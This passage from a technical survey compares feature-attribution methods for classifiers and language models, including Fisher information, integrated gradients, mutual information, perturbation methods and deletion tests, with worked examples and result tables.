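|---|---|
| Open | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| Yes/no | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| All together | 0.56 to 0.77 |

The figures for all questions together look better partly because open questions are much more susceptible than yes/no questions, and both methods detect that difference. The figures for each type better show whether the estimate can rank similar questions, and it does this poorly for yes/no questions.

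The two methods also give different results on whether real entities are less susceptible than invented ones. Sampling showed a slight but consistent difference in that direction, while the Fisher estimate showed almost none. The paper suggests that the Fisher estimate's assumptions may be responsible. A context such as "The capital of Ireland is Rome" is also not a small change. I would use the Fisher estimate to search a large set of open questions for promising cases and then measure those by sampling.

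The absolute values from sampling and the Fisher estimate aren't comparable. The Fisher figures are not estimates in nats, because the assumed size of the changes is arbitrary. For one group of questions, the average was 0.27 with sampling and 0.04 with the Fisher estimate. For another, the averages were 1.05 and 0.14. The ratio between the groups is similar for both methods.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses Fisher information to score each token of a prompt. Its Fisher Scope measures how strongly a small change to a token's embedding can shift the model's whole next-token distribution. To save time, it uses only the final-layer direction to which that distribution is most sensitive. This takes one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Using 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

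Each method's scores were tested by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the fall in the log probability of the correct next token. Fisher Scope did better than gradient times input in all 12 combinations of six models and two datasets, and better than integrated gradients in 11. The improvements over gradient times input were small, between 0.02 and 0.11, compared with gradient times input's own results of 0.77 to 1.72. Still, the result is encouraging because Fisher Scope measures influence on the whole output distribution and the test used the probability of only one token.

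Fisher Scope leaves out how sensitive the distribution is in the chosen direction. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens for one prediction, but it means the scores are not amounts of information and we can't compare them between predictions.

### Back-propagation designed to preserve mutual information

Back-propagation computes gradients by working backwards through a network, layer by layer. Some attribution methods change its rules to produce clearer pictures, but several of these give almost the same picture whichever label they are supposed to explain. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, tried to derive a better rule from information theory. They wanted to split each image into a part that contains all the information about the output and a part that contains none:

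1. Take the network's score for one label, and fit a function that reconstructs the activity of the layer below as closely as possible.
2. Use that reconstruction to reconstruct the next layer down, and continue to the input.
3. To explain a particular image, set every neuron that was inactive for that image to zero in the reconstruction.
4. Combine the fitted weights from all the layers to get a score for each pixel.

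Without the third step, all images of the same handwritten digit get nearly the same scores.

Despite its name, the method is only loosely connected to mutual information. Deng and colleagues cite Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty about the input according to how often its reconstruction is wrong, but they minimize the squared error instead. Nobody can reconstruct an image exactly from a single number, so the reconstruction is nearly always wrong and the limit is very weak. Any function that gives a different result for every value of the output also preserves all the information in that output, so preserving information can't determine which pixels should get high scores. The method never calculates mutual information, and its scores are not in nats.

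It did perform well in the experiments. When Deng and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into three small classifiers, the output scores changed by an average of 10% to 21%. They also tested two larger networks on photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. They selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the box contained and counted how many were inside it:

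| Method | VGG19 network | ResNet50 network |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information-preserving back-propagation | 65% | 66% |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image | 52% | 54% |
| Plain gradients | 35% | 37% |

In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the highlighted area also moved to the matching animal when the label changed. But a method can highlight the object without showing what the network used. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also contribute to the prediction. The results show that the method locates objects well, but not that it measures information or that it succeeds because it preserves information.

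### A learned token for missing text

Integrated gradients for text often use a vector of zeros as the baseline. Most language models never see this vector in training, so their response to it may have little to do with the absence of a word. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in missing text. During training, they replaced random tokens with a mask token, which the model learned to treat as a position with no information. They then calculated integrated gradients from the mask token's embedding to the real token's embedding.

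This makes the baseline meaningful, but the model was trained on complete tokens and masks, not on the embeddings between them. If only one token moves along the path, the intermediate steps are unnecessary. That token's score is the difference between the model's output with the token and its output with the mask, and running the model twice gives this difference exactly.

Training with masks also makes it easier to estimate mutual information. When a token is masked, a well-trained model's prediction should be close to its average prediction over the tokens that could fill the gap. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without the token therefore estimates the pointwise mutual information. This takes one extra run per token, whereas Shilpika and colleagues' method needs a run for every word in the vocabulary. Madsen and colleagues instead explain an output token's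 raw score, which can rise without the token becoming more probable if other tokens' scores rise too.

We can't add a learned mask to an existing model without more training. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure whether the mask improves the token scores. The argument for the mask is strong in principle, but a comparison with a zero baseline on the same model would be more convincing.

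### Redundancy and the choice of method

Redundant elements affect mutual information and gradient-based attribution differently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both −1 or both 1. One classifier computes sigmoid(4x₁) and another computes sigmoid(2x₁ + 2x₂), so they make the same prediction for every input that occurs.

| Score | sigmoid(4x₁) | sigmoid(2x₁ + 2x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1) from zero | 0.482 and 0 | 0.241 and 0.241 |
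| Mutual information of each element alone | 0.603 and 0.603 | 0.603 and 0.603 |
| Mutual information given the other element | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Integrated gradients can tell the classifiers apart because they measure how the output changes when x₁ and x₂ vary separately. This matters if someone might later change one column without the other. Mutual information depends only on the predictions for inputs that occur, so it can't distinguish the two classifiers.

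Integrated gradients can also assign zero to a necessary element. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets the whole score, although the output would be zero if x₂ were zero. Shapley values give each element half.

The practical differences are as follows:

| | Gradient or gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Fisher information | Mutual information |
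|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How would a tiny change affect this prediction? | What accounts for the difference from the baseline prediction? | How much would small random changes affect the output distribution? | How much do predictions across the data depend on this element? |
| Access | Model internals | Model internals | Model internals | Inputs and output probabilities |
| Cost | One backward pass per input | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes per input | Up to one backward pass per label, for each input | One run per input for the total; many more for each element |
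| Sign | Positive or negative | Positive or negative | Never negative | Never negative, but pointwise scores can be |
| Saturation | Score close to zero | Detects the effect if the baseline is outside the flat region | Score too low | Measures the full effect |
| Duplicated elements | Depends on how the model uses each copy | Depends on how the model uses each copy | Depends on how the model uses each copy | Each copy is informative alone but adds nothing to the other |

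Computing both kinds of score and looking for disagreements can be useful. If an element has high mutual information but its gradients are close to zero, the classifier may be saturated, or it may ignore the element and use a correlated one instead. Integrated gradients can help separate these cases, because they are always zero for an element the classifier ignores. If the gradients are large but the mutual information is close to zero, the element may hardly vary in the data, like an instruction that appears at the start of every prompt.

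## Comparison with perturbation-based attribution

Perturbation methods remove an element from the input, then compare the predictions with and without it. Mutual information does the same and averages the comparison over inputs. The methods disagree largely because they remove elements in different ways, and a careful comparison can't make up for an unrealistic removal.

### Four methods on one input

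*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into one scheme. It describes each method by how it removes elements, which model behaviour it examines (such as one label's probability, or the loss), and how it combines the results from removing different sets of elements. Four well-known methods make these choices as follows.

Occlusion replaces the element with a fixed value, such as grey for part of an image, and subtracts the label's new probability from its original probability. Prediction difference analysis averages the predictions over sampled values of the element and subtracts log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], instead of probabilities. LIME changes random combinations of elements many times, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the change in the label's probability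 among the elements. It usually uses independent sampling, though one version uses conditional sampling.

Take the model from the section on dividing the total, where the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common and give label 1 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. These are the scores for label 1 at the input 01:

| Method | Removal | Comparison | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to 0 | Difference in probability | 0 | 0.200 |
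| Prediction difference analysis | Average over values | Difference in log-odds | −1.253 | 0.539 |
| LIME | Random changes | Coefficients of a linear fit | −0.600 | 0.200 |
| SHAP | Average over values | Difference in probability, averaged over orders | −0.300 | 0.100 |
| Pointwise mutual information | Average over values | Logarithm of the ratio | −0.693 | 0.405 |
| Information gain | Average over values | KL divergence over all labels | 0.184 | 0.028 |

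X₁ is the main reason label 1 is unlikely, but occlusion gives it a score of zero because the replacement value equals its actual value. The LIME coefficients are twice the SHAP scores because LIME compares an element's actual value with a changed one, while SHAP compares it with an average that includes the actual value. With two labels, the log-odds score is the pointwise mutual information for label 1 minus that for label 0, or −0.693 − 0.560 for X₁.

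Some methods replace a removed element with its mean. This gives the average prediction if the elements are independent and the model is linear, as Covert and colleagues point out, but few models that need explaining are linear.

They also show that with conditional sampling, every method in their scheme has a meaning in probability or information theory. For example, a method that uses one label's log probability measures pointwise mutual information, and one that uses the average loss over a dataset measures mutual information under the same conditions as SAGE. Most of the 26 methods don't use conditional sampling, so their scores are at best approximations of these quantities.

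### Removing one element at a time

Occlusion and prediction difference analysis both remove one element and keep the rest. If we remove the element by conditional sampling and compare the predictions by information gain, the average score over a dataset is the element's conditional influence. This follows from applying the KL form of mutual information with the other elements held fixed, then averaging over their values.

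In the example model, the gains for X₁ at the four inputs are 0.226, 0.184, 0.184 and 0.226 nats. Their mean is 0.205 nats, which is the conditional influence given earlier. Differences in probability can't replace the gains here because, for X₁, they are −0.3 at two inputs and 0.3 at the other two, so they average to zero.

The score therefore has the weakness of conditional influence: two duplicated elements both get zero, because conditional sampling puts the missing value back. Other kinds of removal create inputs in which the copies disagree. Take the two classifiers from the previous section, with x₁ and x₂ always equal, both −1 or both 1. For label 1 at the input (1, 1), the scores are:

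| Score | sigmoid(4x₁) | sigmoid(2x₁ + 2x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with zero | 0.482 and 0 | 0.101 and 0.101 |
| SHAP, independent sampling | 0.482 and 0 | 0.241 and 0.241 |
| SHAP, conditional sampling | 0.241 and 0.241 | 0.241 and 0.241 |
| Information gain, one element removed | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The first two rows show which column each classifier uses, but only by using inputs that never occur. The last two rows depend only on inputs that occur, so they are the same for both classifiers. Removing x₁ and x₂ together gives an information gain of 0.603 nats for either classifier, so removing related elements as a group is a useful check before concluding that none of them matters.

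### Information maps for images

Nearly every pixel in an image is almost a duplicate of its neighbours. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) therefore remove square patches, usually 8 pixels wide, and score each one by pointwise mutual information and information gain.

Earlier perturbation-based methods can misjudge how important part of an input is because of what they replace it with. Prediction difference analysis, for example, fills gaps in images with values from a Gaussian distribution. VGG19, an image classifier, gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.44 for "ptarmigan". Filling part of the background this way cut the probability to 0.16, while filling part of the bird cut it only to 0.19. The background produced the larger drop even though it wasn't more important, because patches of random colour are unlike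 anything in the training photographs and a classifier's confidence often collapses on unfamiliar images. Comparing the probabilities on a logarithmic scale would still rank the background higher, at ln(0.44/0.16) = 1.01 nats against 0.84 for the bird.

Their remedy was a better filler, which they call PatchSampler. It is a neural network that predicts the colours in a patch from the area around it, and they trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With PatchSampler, replacing the background hardly changed the bird's probability. The full procedure is:

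1. Run the classifier on the original image and save the probabilities.
2. Take a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and give PatchSampler the surrounding area of 24 by 24.
3. Draw eight versions of the patch, put each one into the image, and run the classifier on all eight images.
4. Average the probabilities for each label.
5. Compare the average with the original prediction to get the patch's pointwise mutual information for a chosen label and its information gain over all labels.
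6. Divide each score equally among the pixels of the patch, then repeat for the other patches.

This produces two maps, and the pointwise map can show evidence against a label. VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, a kind of antelope, and the map for "ox" was positive on the face and negative on the horns. All the hartebeests in the training photographs had horns, but not all the oxen did. In photographs of playground swings, the person on the swing was stronger evidence for "swing" than the swing itself, probably because most training photographs of swings showed someone sitting on one.

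The information-gain map does not require choosing a label, which helps when the classifier is undecided. For one image, the three most probable labels were "bassoon" (0.08), "stethoscope" (0.07) and "horn" (0.07). The map highlighted the stethoscope, so that part of the image affected the prediction most, although the top label was wrong.

Yi and colleagues ran a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet images with VGG19. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted label. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better because it means the probability fell sooner. The pointwise map had the smallest average area of all the methods tested, both when grey replaced the deleted pixels and when a separate image generator filled them in. Replacing PatchSampler with Gaussian values, noise, black or the patch's average colour made the result worse, which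 is good evidence that the removal step matters. In a separate check, deleting the regions with negative scores raised the classifier's confidence.

The drawback is computing time. A pair of maps took up to half an hour per image on one graphics card. Moving the patch one pixel at a time across an image 224 pixels wide gives 47,089 patches, and eight draws for each require about 377,000 runs of the classifier. Larger steps can cut the time to a couple of minutes.

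Two draws per patch gave almost identical maps, but they were compared by correlation, which doesn't detect an error that raises all scores in proportion. The approximation in the section on estimation implies that the average information gain is about 1/n too high with n draws per patch, or 12.5% with eight and 50% with two. Two draws may therefore be enough to locate the important patches, but not to measure how many bits they carry.

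PatchSampler outputs a separate distribution for each pixel and colour, so its samples ignore how pixels within a patch vary together unless the pixels are drawn one after another. A patch in the middle of a large, uniform object can score low because the surrounding pixels make it predictable, and choosing a larger patch changes the map. VGG19 dates from 2014 and is far behind the image models of 2026, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how current models process images.

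### Learning which parts to keep

Other methods look for a small part of the input that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Several of them use mutual information as the objective, but they select part of the input with a mask instead of dividing the total among all the inputs.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method called L2X. The user chooses a number k, and a neural network, the selector, learns to pick the k elements of each input that together carry the most information about the predicted label. The objective is to maximize I(Y;X_S), where S can differ from input to input. Computing this directly would require the classifier's average prediction for every possible selection, so L2X uses a lower bound. A second network, Q, predicts the label from the selected elements alone, and

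I(Y;X_S) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−ln Q(Y|X_S)].

The term in the average is Q's cross-entropy loss. Since H(Y) is fixed, training both networks to reduce the loss raises the bound. The selector normally either keeps or drops each input, which would stop gradients from reaching it, so during training L2X uses random weights close to 0 or 1 instead.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words from each IMDb film review, then gave the original classifier only those words, with zeros for the rest. The classifier made the same prediction as for the full review about 91% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole review. For images of the digits 3 and 8, the classifier made the same prediction from four of the 49 patches as from the full image 95.8% of the time. Once trained, L2X's selector explains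 an input in a single run, whereas LIME and the usual version of SHAP need thousands of runs of the classifier.

The selection itself can carry information, though. The selector receives the entire review, so it could pick the first word whenever the classifier predicts "positive" and the second whenever it predicts "negative". Q would learn this code, and the apparent information could approach the full 0.693 nats even if every review began with "The film". Covert and colleagues explain that Q learns the right averages only if the choice of elements doesn't depend on the input. The 91% figure doesn't come from such a code, because it uses the original classifier, which never learned one. But the bound could still be misleading as a measure of information.

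A second kind of mask adds noise to an element instead of removing it completely. Let Z be a noisy copy of the input X. The information bottleneck objective is to maximize

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

The first term keeps the prediction intact, and the second penalizes any information about the input that passes through the noise. The user sets β, and a higher value means more noise. Early versions added the noise inside the network because the calculation assumes roughly Gaussian values, which is more reasonable for deep layers than for pixels. The resulting maps had to be stretched to the size of the image, which made them blurry.

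*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces InputIBA, which gets around this problem in three stages. It first finds a mask for a deep layer, and next looks for a mask on the pixels that has the same effect on that layer. It then uses that pixel mask as the starting assumption when optimizing the objective for the pixels. In practice, the classifier's cross-entropy loss replaces the first term of the objective. On 2,000 ImageNet images, InputIBA did best on deletion and on the reverse test, insertion, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image first. It scored 0.476 on a measure of how well the map fits a box around the object, against 0.421 for the next best methods. Each map took 24 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is complicated and that treating the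 pixels as independent is only an approximation.

In 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, simplified the second term. A network chooses a signal-to-noise ratio for every colour value in the image, and training minimizes

cross-entropy loss + β × average logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

Lowering the ratio always lowers I(X;Z), so the objective doesn't need to calculate the information. A second network, trained to remove noise, does that afterwards. Its squared error shows how uncertain each colour value is at a given noise level, and half the integral of that error over signal-to-noise ratios gives the information in nats. These are some of the results for VGG16, a close relative of VGG19:

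| Method | Colour values needed for 90% confidence | Insertion score minus deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based mask | 2.5% | 0.854 |
| InputIBA | 13.2% | 0.841 |
| Bottleneck in a deep layer | 16.5% | 0.774 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5% | 0.156 |

The large improvement in the first column is on a test that adds the top-scoring values to an image of pure noise until the classifier is confident, which is nearly what the training objective rewards. The improvement in the second column is much smaller. A few scattered colour values on a background of noise are also unlike any photograph, so they may trigger the classifier even if it doesn't rely on them in normal images. Although the method perturbs pixels, it needs access to the model's internals because training the mask sends gradients through the classifier.

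The estimated amounts of information are also open to question, because the published procedure trains the noise-removing network on a single image. If the program does exactly that, a perfect network would memorize the image, and both its error and the estimated information would be zero. The calculation needs a distribution of images, because an input that never varies carries no information.

None of these masks divides the total influence among the inputs. L2X measures the information in a whole set, but not how much each member adds. If two elements are duplicates and k is 1, it picks one of them arbitrarily, although they are equally informative. The bottleneck methods give each pixel an amount, but it measures how much of the pixel's own value gets through the noise, not how much the pixel reveals about the label. With 1,000 labels, the total influence can't exceed ln 1,000, or about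 6.9 nats. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each let through 0.01 nats, the map would add up to 1,505 nats. Changing β would also change that sum without changing the classifier.

### What deletion tests measure

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from deletion tests, which have the same problem as the methods because they also remove elements. If a test replaces pixels with grey, the probability may fall because the important pixels are gone or because the image now looks strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution methods with random masking on ImageNet and concludes that both causes contribute to the fall. A method whose top pixels are scattered can therefore get a different result from one whose top pixels form a compact block, even if deleting either set removes the same amount of information.

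The classifier's confidence also affects the deletion score. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out that a change in calibration alone can shift the score, which makes the test unsuitable for comparing explanations of different models. For example, if the probability is 0.9 at first and 0.1 after each of two deletions, the average is 0.367. At a temperature of 2, the same three predictions become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average rises to 0.417, even though the classifier's top labels and the order of deletion stay the same.

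Even a test with perfect filling would favour some questions over others. Suppose the example model also has an exact copy of X₁, and every element of the input is 1, so that label 1 has a probability of 0.9. Removing only X₁ or only its copy changes nothing, so the leave-one-out information gain is zero for each of them. For X₂, it is 0.037 nats.

| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
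|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂, then both copies of X₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.700 |
| Both copies of X₁, then X₂ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The second order has the lower area, although the leave-one-out scores correctly describe the effect of removing a single element. The test removes elements cumulatively, so a low area is evidence that a ranking is good for cumulative removal. It doesn't check whether the sizes of the scores are accurate, because any scores that produce the same order get the same area.

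### When the removed region reveals the class

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a new classifier on images with the top-scoring pixels missing. A sharp fall in accuracy is taken as a sign that those pixels were important. Rong and colleagues found that this test can fail because the shape of the missing region may itself reveal the class.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, and the test blacks it out. The black area still shows which side the object was on, so a new classifier trained on the blacked-out images can get every answer right. The test would then give the method a poor score even though it highlighted the correct region.

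Let C be the true class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Rong and colleagues split the information that decides the test into three terms:

I(C;x′) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The first term is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it cancels the second only if the mask is hard to detect in the image. In the left-or-right example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.693 nats. With black filling, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and the test result is 0.693 nats. With a filling that completely hid where the object had been, the third term would also be 0.693 nats and the result would correctly be zero.

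The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks from one method, with no pixel colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

The remedy is to fill in the missing pixels in a way that is difficult to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, a program solves for all of them at once, then adds a little random noise. This takes much less computation than using an image generator, though a network can still detect some of the filling.

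Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods by deleting either the most important or the least important pixels first. A good method should do well on both tests, but with a fixed filling colour the two rankings were unrelated. With the new filling they mostly agreed:

| Rankings compared | Correlation, fixed colour | Correlation, new filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
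| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

One version of integrated gradients, which averages over noisy copies of the image, moved from last to first among the four variants when the most important pixels were removed first instead of last. Because tests with and without retraining agree, retraining is rarely worth the extra time. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining and more than an hour with the standard retraining test.

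This casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. In the retraining test for InputIBA, accuracy hardly fell until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients had not found the important pixels. If they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the shape of the filled areas may have kept accuracy high. Still, consistent rankings can be wrong if the tests share a fault, and a correlation of 0.61 leaves plenty of disagreement.

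### Scores from the data alone

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) avoid the removal problem by leaving inputs unaltered. They argue that an explanation is valid only if it comes from unmodified data, because a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur is irrelevant to its normal use. This requirement would rule out occlusion, LIME and the usual version of SHAP.

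Their own method, DFAX, needs only a dataset and the label the classifier chose for each input. For one element of one input, the score is

density of its value among inputs with the same predicted label − density of its value among all other inputs.

DFAX gives the word "dull" a high score in a negative review if the word is common in reviews that the classifier labeled negative and rare in the others. For numerical columns, it estimates the density by smoothing over nearby values. DFAX is very fast because it doesn't need to run the classifier again.

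The information measure closest to DFAX is the pointwise version of element influence, ln[p(y|xⱼ)/p(y)]. By Bayes' rule, this equals ln[p(xⱼ|y)/p(xⱼ)], so both scores compare how common a value is under one label with how common it is elsewhere. DFAX subtracts densities instead of taking the logarithm of a ratio, so its scores are not in nats and don't average to mutual information.

Because DFAX scores one element at a time, it also has the limitations of element influence. It gives both inputs of an exclusive-or a score of zero. In the earlier loan example, the classifier uses home ownership and ignores home insurance, but DFAX gives an insured homeowner 1 for ownership and 0.8 for insurance, because 90% of the approved applicants have insurance and only 10% of the rejected ones do. DFAX also normally uses only the top label, so it can miss influence that mutual information detects. In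 the example model, X₂ changes the probabilities but never the top label, so its DFAX score is zero, although its element influence is 0.020 nats.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images, with a different classifier for many of them. It came first or second on nine. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
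|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| LIME fitted to real neighbouring inputs | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP, independent sampling | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random order | 0.571 | 0.584 |

Another test kept half of the 314 genes in each breast tissue sample and replaced the others with random values. The classifier's answer stayed the same for 95.6% of the samples when DFAX selected the genes to keep, and for 79.5% when the neighbour-based version of LIME did.

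These margins are large, but the tests fill deleted elements with random numbers that ignore every relationship between columns. Those inputs are as unrealistic as the ones Li and Ting object to in other methods. They reply that their rule applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating it, but an unrealistic test can still produce an unreliable ranking. SHAP did worse than random order on insertion, which is a warning sign. Li and Ting also tuned each method's settings on the average of the same two scores, using separate inputs, so the results show how well each method can do on this test. They didn't include a mutual-information score, so the comparison doesn't show whether DFAX ranks elements better than element influence would.

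### Tests with known answers

Artificial data avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which inputs matter. Chen and colleagues created four datasets with ten or so inputs, trained a network on each, and checked whether the attribution methods ranked the right inputs highest. On a smooth version of exclusive-or, L2X, SHAP and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT did best. When the label depended on the sum of four squared inputs, every method was close to perfect. L2X came first on a more irregular formula and on data where the important inputs changed from one example to another. The test assumes that the networks learned the intended rule, which Chen and colleagues inferred from the networks' low error rates. They also gave L2X the correct number of inputs to select.

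With language models, researchers can often delete part of a prompt, generate new answers and see what changes. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use such measurements in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* to check models' explanations of their own behavior. In one of their nine tasks, a model sees several parts of a prompt and predicts which would affect its output most if removed. In another, it predicts whether an edit would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, predicted that a short misleading addition to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers. The addition changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

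That benchmark's answer key could be used to compare attribution methods, though the benchmark doesn't do this itself. Deleting a paragraph from a prompt usually leaves a normal prompt, so it is less likely than deleting pixels to produce an input unlike the training data. The corresponding test for mutual information is to hold back some inputs, estimate each element's influence from the rest, and check how well the element predicts the classifier's probabilities on the held-back inputs. The drop in cross-entropy loss is in nats, the same unit as the score, so it tests the size of the score as well as the ranking.
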